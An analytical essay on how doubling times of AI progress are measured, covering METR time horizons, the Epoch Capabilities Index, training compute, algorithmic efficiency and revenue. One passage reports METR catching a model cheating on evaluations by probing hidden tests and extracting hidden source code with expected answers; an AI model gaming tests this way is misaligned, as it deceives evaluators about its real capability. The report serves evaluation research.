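Growth that is exponential or faster on one measure can be slower than exponential on the logarithm of that measure. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If this continues, the measure follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and its doubling time keeps shrinking. The logarithm of the measure is 0.05t², which grows more slowly than any exponential and has a doubling time that keeps lengthening.

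Neither curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that the two scales must agree on whether this happens, because if a quantity grows without limit before some date, so does its logarithm. Singular growth is therefore less arbitrary than exponential growth, unless one of the two scales has a ceiling.

### Does the time horizon have a better claim?

Lewis argues that neither the ECI nor the time horizon has a privileged axis. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the curve that Epoch AI assumes between a model's ability and its benchmark results. The paper behind the index used an S-shaped curve, but a straight line cut off at both ends fitted the data about equally well. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall trend, and worries more that the benchmarks have changed along with the models. In his analysis, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate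 models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that newer models are good at. This could make steady progress look like a sudden acceleration, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

Lewis argues that each additional six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks a model completes corresponds to roughly one doubling of its time horizon, so linear growth in the score means exponential growth in the horizon. He suggests that this happens because the time a person needs for a task seems to rise exponentially with its difficulty. If the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete rises steadily, the human time those tasks require would then grow exponentially. A commenter under his post similarly argues that a linear ECI and an exponential time horizon express the same progress in different units.

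Lewis also finds it implausible that the time horizon is proportional to capability, because the latest doubling would then always add more capability than all earlier progress combined. But the same is true of anything that grows exponentially, including money. The objection is a reason not to equate the time horizon with capability, though the horizon's own doubling time is no less real.

*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* criticises most benchmark plots on similar grounds but makes an exception for time horizons, because they estimate a real-world quantity. Its author discloses a friendship with one of the METR researchers involved. An hour of human work exists as a unit outside the benchmark, and zero hours is a true zero. Employers also pay for labour by the hour. Lewis concedes this but replies that a task has no fixed length, since a less able person might need several times as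 long. This makes the level of the horizon uncertain, but if all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time is unchanged.

A doubling time therefore makes more sense for the time horizon than for the ECI, as long as what doubles is hours of human work on METR's kinds of tasks. But the horizon is a poor guide to how useful AI is. Lewis notes that it rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Taken at face value, those estimates mean that output per engineer grew by half while the horizon grew fivefold.

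### How a time horizon could become infinite

Ord warns that a time horizon can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. He compares it to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs before it breaks down. A system that never fails has an infinite mean time between failures, but its reliability has only reached 100%.

Suppose an AI system succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks and its success rate rises by one percentage point a month. At first it fails about once every ten hours. After five months it succeeds at 95% and fails once every 20 hours. The next doubling, to 40 hours, takes two and a half months, and the one after that takes five weeks. The success rate rises in a straight line throughout, but each doubling of the time between failures takes half as long as the last, as in the speed explosion that Chalmers described, and the time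 between failures becomes infinite after ten months.

Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the choice of measure. An AI system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of tasks in METR's benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they were. Ord notes that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that other systems might solve harder problems with much less compute. He also doubts that longer horizons alone would rapidly shorten the generation time of AI development, because they measure duration, not speed.

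A shrinking doubling time for the time horizon could therefore mean that AI progress is accelerating, or that models are running out of ways to fail at a particular set of tasks. Checking a second measure that cannot become infinite, such as the success rate on harder tasks, would help to tell these apart.

### Revenue, adoption and prices

Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI progress, since measuring in dollars doesn't require a theory of intelligence. But even quantities with natural units can have very different doubling times. Anthropic's stated revenue run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. That is 2.4 doublings in five months, or about one every two months. In recent US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, a doubling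 time of two years and four months.

These figures differ by a factor of about 13 but don't contradict each other. A company's revenue can grow because existing customers spend more or because it takes customers from its rivals, while the adoption figure counts each firm once, however much it uses AI. Adoption also can't exceed 100%, so from 22% it can double only twice more. The same change looks slower when measured by the firms that don't use AI. Their share fell from 82% to 78%, a rate that would halve it every nine years.

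Revenue has no such fixed ceiling, but it cannot outgrow the economy for long. A commenter under Lewis's post calculated that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. So although the recent doubling time accurately describes a few months of growth, it would be absurd to extrapolate it over a few years.

The price of using AI can be measured per token or per piece of completed work. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Zhu, in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), collected list prices for 3,208 models from February 2024 to August 2026. To estimate the price of completed work, Zhu multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it wrote to complete a fixed set of tests.

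The price per token and the price per task can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might cost $10 per million tokens and need 20 million tokens for the tests, for a total of $200. Its successor costs $5 per million but reasons at greater length and needs 60 million tokens, so the tests cost $300. A third model costs $4 per million and needs 20 million tokens, so the tests cost $80. The price per token falls at every step. The price per task rises by 50% from the first model to the second but falls by 60% from the first to the third, so whether the two measures agree depends on the period chosen.

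The historical prices per task are also partly estimated, because Zhu applies token counts from July or August 2026 to all earlier months, which affects 66% of the observations. Each model's price per task can therefore change only when its list price changes. The two measures can diverge when buyers switch models, but not when a single model begins to use more tokens.

### Four questions for any doubling time

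A quoted doubling time should specify what is doubling, on which scale, at what reliability and over which dates. "AI doubles every four months" omits all four. A usable version would be "In 2024, the length of software tasks that the best models could complete with 50% reliability doubled about every four months, with length measured in hours of skilled human work."

The choice of reliability threshold can change the number of doublings even when everything else is fixed. Between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, or 1.3 doublings. According to Lewis, the 80% horizon rose by only about 40%, or half a doubling. A company that can check and discard failed attempts may care about the 50% horizon, but one that needs dependable work should look at the 80% or 99% horizon.

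The estimated doubling time can also depend on the period measured. METR estimates seven months for the whole period since 2019, but possibly four months for 2024 alone.

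## Doubling times of compute and algorithmic efficiency

Training compute has the most clearly defined doubling time of the quantities researchers use to track AI progress, because it is a count of operations. Developers rarely publish the figure, however, so outsiders have to reconstruct it. Algorithmic efficiency is even harder to measure because nobody can count it directly, and estimates of its doubling time range from two months to almost two years.

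### Reconstructing one model's compute

One way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilization

Utilization is the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days at 40% utilization, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

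The other way starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the adjustments. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those count in this calculation.

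An analyst can do both calculations for an openly documented model and check that they agree, but for a closed model the number of chips, the length of the run and the number of parameters may all be guesses. Small errors hardly matter, because the largest runs have grown 10,000-fold since 2020. If the analyst assumes 40% utilization and the developer reached only 30%, for example, the estimate is a third too high.

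Omitting a whole stage of training is a more serious error. The second formula usually covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend compute on post-training, in which the model practises tasks and learns from feedback. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish this figure, among others. If outsiders overlook a growing share of total compute, they will underestimate its growth and so overestimate its doubling time.

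### Fitting the trend

With estimates for many models, analysts fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

log10(compute) = a + b · (release date in years)

The slope b is the number of tenfold increases in compute per year. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), it is 0.7 for frontier language models since 2020. Compute therefore grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or 5, each year, and the doubling time is log10(2) / 0.7 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 4x to 6x a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 4.6 to 6 months.

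The estimated doubling time depends on which models count as frontier models. Epoch AI includes a language model if it was among the five largest by compute when it came out. A trend line fitted to all new models would also reflect how many small developers had entered the field.

A growth rate estimated from only a few years of data can be very misleading. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5x a year. Its data covered less than six years, from the image classifier AlexNet to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's longer series, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, shows growth of 4x to 5x a year since 2010. If OpenAI's rate had held for eight years after 2018, the largest runs would now use about 800 times as much compute as they would if growth had been 5x a year.

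There are only informal guesses, not documented estimates, of the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run grew 5x a year for the next sixteen months, it would reach about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but nobody outside the companies can check that extrapolation. Epoch AI's counts of large models cover only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate, so they omit models whose developers disclose too little.

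Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year and that the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 1.49x a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x, close to the measured growth in compute. At these rates, spending doubles every 6.6 months and performance per dollar every 1.7 years. Part of the extra money paid for longer training runs, which contributed about a third of the scaling since 2018, according to Epoch AI.

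Final training runs also use only a small part of a developer's compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for final runs in 2024 and 90% for experiments. The total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter doubles every nine months, which is slower than the growth in compute for the largest training runs. Those runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever.

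### Holding performance fixed

Measuring algorithmic efficiency requires a fixed performance target, and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, is a convenient one. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match it by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is nine and a half doublings of efficiency in seven years, or one about every nine months.

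A single target might be unrepresentative, especially if many people have tried to beat it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, therefore used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Across these models, the compute needed to predict text equally well halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (reported in Tadepalli, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). This is a gain of 2.7x a year, often rounded to 3x, which would mean a doubling time of 7.6 months.

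Newer models tend to have both better algorithms and more compute, so it is hard to tell which of the two improved their performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate them with the equation

C = k · ln F + b

where C is a model's capability on an early version of the ECI scale and F is its training compute. The slope k expresses how much capability additional compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They first estimated k within families of models that differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. They then used it to work out b for leading models released at different times. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. They found an average k of 0.168 and a Δb of 0.297, which gives a gain of about 6x a year and a doubling time of 4.6 months.

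The least certain part of the estimate is k, because Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three model families, all from Meta and with four models each. LLaMA and LLaMA 2 gave slopes of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply efficiency gains of 5x and 4x a year. LLaMA 3.1 gave a lower slope of 0.12, which implies a gain of 20x a year, because if compute adds less capability, better algorithms must account for more of the progress. Including the statistical uncertainty in each family widens the range to 1x to 50x a year, or from no progress to a doubling every two months. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to drop it. Without it, their central estimate would be 4x to 5x a year.

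For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained historical designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to frontier scale. For small models, at the performance of a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) trained with 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with the LSTM, an older design. At 2023 compute levels, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer made training about 350 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied that gain by 3.7, and innovations that help equally at every scale multiplied it by another 2.6, for a total factor of about 3,360.

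Tadepalli reports a total gain of 6,930x for the same work. The difference is only one doubling in eleven years, which shortens the doubling time from 11.3 months to 10.3. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at frontier scale.

Two other estimates concern different kinds of efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, estimates the efficiency of inference, the running of a finished model. Tadepalli reports that they used the falling prices of open models and removed the part of the decline due to better hardware. The other estimate is of catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute later developers need to match an earlier leader. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated it at 16x to 60x a year.

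| Estimate | Data and method | Gain per year (interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | statistical fit to 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x (1.8x–6.3x) | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues | benchmark scores, with slopes from three LLaMA families | 6x (1x–50x) | 4.6 months |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small scale | retraining of older designs | 1.5x | 21 months |
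| The same, frontier scale | extrapolation from the experiments | 2.5x | 9 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | inference prices of open models, 2024–2025 | 3.2x (1.5x–6.8x) | 7 months |
| MIRI's Technical Governance Team | catch-up with earlier leaders | 16x–60x | 2–3 months |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the target is reachable, can copy published methods and can train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Catch-up progress therefore shows how quickly a given capability becomes affordable to others, while a leader working on the next model has nobody to copy. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because the follower's total omits the compute that went into the stronger model. Even so, their central estimate rose from 6x to 9x a year when they tracked the models with the best algorithms of their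 time instead of the most capable ones.

If followers can copy, they should also need fewer experiments and devote a larger share of their research compute to final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of two Chinese developers and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. It considers the evidence inconclusive.

Training efficiency can even appear to fall while inference efficiency rises. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much to train it. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, but that includes the effects of cheaper hardware, pricing changes and distillation. *The Price of Progress* puts the algorithmic part at only about a factor of 3 a year, based on a small set of open models over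 a year and a half.

Recent data are also scarce. The dataset of 231 models ends in 2023, and the newest model in the LLaMA families used to determine k is from 2024. None of the estimates in the table directly measures the methods behind the closed models of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues also quote two estimates that cover everything developers do to improve a model, including post-training: 3.5x a year and, from 2026, 10x a year. Tadepalli gives an interval of about 2x to 37x for the 3.5x estimate. With intervals this wide, most of the estimates for leading models are compatible with one another, and a central value of 3x is more a convention than a measurement.

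### Adding the growth rates

Because effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, their yearly growth factors multiply and their growth rates add:

growth rate of effective compute = ln 5 + ln 3 = 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71 per year

With compute growing 5x and efficiency 3x a year, effective compute thus grows 15x a year. Its doubling time is ln 2 / 2.71 = 0.26 years, or 3.1 months. We can also combine the doubling times directly, because their reciprocals add:

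1/3.1 ≈ 1/5.2 + 1/7.6

Effective compute always doubles faster than either of its components.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, divide the growth differently, into 1.5x a year for hardware, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms. The product is 11.25x a year, which they round down to 10x, so effective compute would double every 3.6 months. Their figure is lower than 15x because of investment, not algorithms. They assume that investment grows 2.5x a year, whereas Epoch AI finds that training costs grow 3.5x.

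The combined doubling time is less uncertain than the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows 5x a year, an efficiency gain of 1.5x a year gives a combined doubling time of 4.1 months, and a gain of 6x gives 2.4 months. The efficiency gains alone imply doubling times of 21 and 4.6 months. Compute growth, which is better measured, narrows the range because it adds the same number of doublings per year in both cases. MIRI's catch-up figure should not be used in this calculation because it describes followers, and multiplying it by the growth of the leaders' compute would give a rate that no developer experiences.

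### When efficiency gains depend on scale

Multiplying the two factors assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives evidence against this. To see what difference it makes, suppose that algorithmic efficiency A depends on both time t and training compute T:

A = a(t) · T^s

Here a(t) is the contribution of new ideas at any scale, and s is how strongly the gains increase with compute. If s is zero, the simple product is correct. Otherwise the growth rate of efficiency at the frontier is the growth rate of a plus s times the growth rate of compute, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs.

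For example, suppose that new ideas improve efficiency by 1.5x a year and that the gains double whenever compute grows tenfold, which means s = 0.3. If compute grows 5x a year, the scale effect contributes another 1.6x, and efficiency at the frontier rises by 2.4x a year. This value of s roughly reproduces the gap between 1.5x and 2.5x in the table, although it could have other causes.

If compute stopped growing, only new ideas would still raise efficiency, and its doubling time would lengthen from nine months to almost 21. An analyst who treated the measured 2.4x a year as independent of compute would wrongly expect the doubling time to stay at nine months. The product of 5x and 2.4x describes the frontier correctly only while compute grows at the old rate, and it never applied to developers who train small models.

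Ho and colleagues acknowledge that k might itself change as algorithms improve, but they did not have enough data to test this.

It is unclear how far the scale effects seen in the past apply to current research, because one change accounts for so much of the measured gain. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, accounts for 72% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured at 2023 compute levels. Without it, the total efficiency gain over eleven years falls from a factor of 3,360 to less than 10, which corresponds to a doubling time of 40 months.

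Genewein and colleagues interpret the evidence differently, attributing most of the improvement to many small changes that add up. This disagreement matters for forecasting because a steady stream of small improvements is likely to continue at a similar rate for some years. If progress depends on rare large improvements, a ten-year average is little help in predicting the next two years, which could include an advance as large as the Transformer or none.

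### From inputs to performance

Trends in compute can indicate early what developers will be able to train. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so outsiders can see much of the hardware for future training runs long before the models exist. Predicting how capable those models will be also requires an estimate of how performance depends on effective compute.

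Genewein and colleagues leave open how capability depends on effective compute. Capability might grow in proportion to effective compute, and so exponentially, or each equal step in capability might require ten times as much effective compute as the last, which would make progress linear. Part of this difference comes from the scale used to measure capability, but the slope is uncertain even on a single scale.

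The same ECI scores and training compute trend imply very different doubling times for algorithmic efficiency, depending on the slope, which is the number of ECI points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of e. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of 6.5 points. At that slope, the recent rise of 14 points a year would require effective compute to grow 8.6x a year. Training compute accounts for 5x, which leaves 1.7x for algorithms, a doubling time of 15 months. The average slope that Ho and colleagues found is equivalent to roughly 4 to 5 points on today's scale. At 4 points, effective compute would have to grow 33x a year, which leaves 6.6x for algorithms, a doubling time of 4.4 months.

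Training inputs also leave out other sources of better performance. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, use additional compute while working on an answer. Since then, the best ECI score has risen more than twice as fast as the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI describes the growth of training compute since 2020 with a single rate, so someone who tracked only that trend would have missed the acceleration.

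Individual models can also depart from the trend. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had already made. If they are right, Grok 4's effective compute was much less exceptional than its training compute.

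## Doubling times of measured capability

Researchers can test finished models without knowing how performance depends on effective compute. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. Its doubling time is about 3.6 months, according to press reports on the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026. METR's earlier estimates range from under three months to six and a half, mainly because their trends start in different years.

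### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR introduced its method in a March 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues. The researchers collect tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from a few seconds to many hours. Each task must be a coherent piece of work with a result that a program can score. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a large team could divide them up. Debugging a complex system would count as one long task, because each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what came before.

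METR then hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. The professionals are new to the material, and METR compares them to freelancers or new hires. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

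Next, the AI model attempts every task several times, with software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR now uses six runs per task, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log2(H/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. If β is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the odds of success are H/t. A model with a four-hour horizon would then have odds of 2 to 1 on a two-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a one-hour task.

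The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed group.

In the last step, METR plots the horizons of the models that were the best of their time against their release dates and fits a straight line:

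log2(H) = a + release date / T

T is the doubling time. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the whole calculation many times with random samples of the tasks and runs.

### One trend, three starting dates

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models and kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because it needed them for the trend since 2019. The table gives the doubling times in days, with intervals where METR reported them.

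| Models released | Old tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
| since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

In the right-hand column, the horizon grows 3.6-fold, 6.9-fold and 17-fold a year. If growth had been constant since 2019, the starting date should make little difference. The whole interval for the trend since 2023 lies below 196.5 days, which suggests a real speed-up. However, the intervals only include uncertainty from sampling tasks and runs, not from having few models or from choosing where the trend begins.

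Starting the trend in 2024 shortens the estimated doubling time because it leaves out nearly all of a period when the horizon hardly grew. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-4o, released 14 months later, had one of about five minutes, which is only half a doubling. The horizon then doubled six times in the 18 months up to Claude Opus 4.5, or about once every 93 days. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, it doubled every 151 days on average.

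The tasks used to measure the horizon may also account for some of the fast growth. Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a small gain in ability can carry a model through that whole range. From GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon rose from five minutes to 60 and doubled about every 80 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, when the horizon was entirely above that range, it doubled every 113 days, which is slower but still far faster than the average since 2019.

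Replacing tasks changed the trend even though nearly the same models were measured. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower early values and higher late ones made the trend line steeper, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and that the new set measures a slightly different quantity.

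If growth sped up only once, in about 2024, later estimates of the doubling time should settle at a new constant, but if it is still speeding up, they should keep getting shorter. The November 2026 figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days that METR found in January for models since 2024. The newer tasks are different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but METR's trend does not show that the doubling time has kept shrinking.

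### How much noise there is in a recent estimate

The January estimates also show how unreliable a doubling time becomes when it rests on a few recent models.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon in minutes (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 (170–729) |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose by a factor of 5.3, or 2.4 doublings, in 273 days, which gives a doubling time of 113 days. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, it rose by a factor of 1.5, or 0.58 doublings, in 109 days, which gives 188 days. The estimates differ because GPT-5 was well above the line between the other two models, so starting from it makes growth look slower.

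The interval for Opus 4.5 extends about one doubling in each direction. An error of that size in the total rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 would put the doubling time anywhere from 80 to 193 days. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the same error could turn the rise into a decline. But the trend since GPT-2 in February 2019 covers about 12.6 doublings, so the error would only move the doubling time to 182 or 213 days. These ranges are somewhat too wide, because the models share most of their tasks and part of the error cancels out. However, ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals for individual horizons by 14%.

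Including older models makes the estimate more stable but can hide a recent change in the trend, which is hard to measure over a short period. Cotra (2026) describes facing this problem as a forecaster in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 she estimated that the long-run trend would take the best horizon from about five hours to somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

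The measurement of Opus 4.6 was too imprecise, however, to show which trend was right. The three doubling times in Time Horizon 1.1, applied to the corrected value of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5, would have predicted 6.3, 7.2 and 8.6 hours at Opus 4.6's release date. The measured value was higher than all three, but its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and included every prediction. If this uncertainty is ignored, the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of 56 days.

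The predictions are easier to tell apart over a longer period. By early September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, they would have reached 13, 22 and 45 hours. According to press accounts of METR's November update, models such as Astra could finish tasks about 40 hours long, or a working week. This is closest to the fastest trend, though the figure comes from a new set of tasks.

### Too few long tasks, and models that cheat

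Time Horizon 1.1 included only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, its 50% point depends on a handful of failures among the longest tasks. Increasing the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 helped, but the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times its estimated horizon, down from 4.4 times.

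In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended.

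The fitted curve was also slightly wrong until March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or five weeks of progress at the current rate. If the correction had affected only the newest model, the average doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 would have risen from 151 days to 159.

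Cheating can distort the results much more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR counts this as cheating because the model exploits a flaw in the test or breaks the rules instead of solving the task.

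Depending on how METR scored these attempts, the model's horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The lowest and highest values are over four and a half doublings apart, or about 17 months of progress at the current rate. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours less than five months earlier, so 11 hours would mean no progress, 71 hours would imply a doubling time of about eight weeks, and 270 hours would imply one of about a month. Estimating a doubling time from this model therefore requires first deciding what counts as a success.

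### Higher reliability and messier work

Succeeding in half of all attempts is a low standard for most jobs. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's chart shows little about dependable performance, and that models would still have plenty of room to improve on the existing tasks if METR required 80% or 95% success.

Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% reliability and about four hours at 80%. If the ratio between the two is exactly four, β in METR's curve is 0.69 and the odds of success on a task of length t are H/t. Extrapolating the curve implies that a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 95% reliability only on tasks of up to 51 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of under ten minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the estimate.

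Time horizons are shorter at higher reliability, but they can still double at the same rate. If β is constant, the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons stay in fixed proportion and so have the same doubling time. METR's 50% and 80% trends are similar, so it expects a similar trend at higher reliability. If β falls, however, the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon, as happened between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

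Figures from real work point to the same problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents at the company completed research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

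We can roughly estimate the horizons by fitting METR's curve to these percentages, assuming that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2 hours and 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of more than a year and a half. The curve became flatter because the odds of success improved more on the long tasks than on the shorter ones.

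Two pairs of percentages are too little data for precise estimates, and 13 minutes is far shorter than the shortest task in either group. But the result fits Naam's finding that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. It also suggests that growth may be slow mainly at high reliability, not in everything the agents do.

The tasks people give agents can change too. OpenAI warns that employees may have handed over different kinds of work as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. If they handed over harder tasks, the figures understate progress. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to only 25% for writing code to run finished models.

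Since its first paper, METR has found that models perform worse on messier tasks. It has also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Its November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. A doubling time measured on coding tasks may therefore not apply to such work.

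### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI covers a wider range of tests than the time horizon and does not need human completion times. Individual benchmarks stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, so no single one can cover the whole period. Epoch AI connects them through the models that took more than one. For each pair of model and benchmark, the index assumes

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

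where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three sets of numbers together, choosing the values that come closest to the published scores. If a model gets 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, the new one must be harder, and its difficulty then helps to place later models that nobody tested on the old one.

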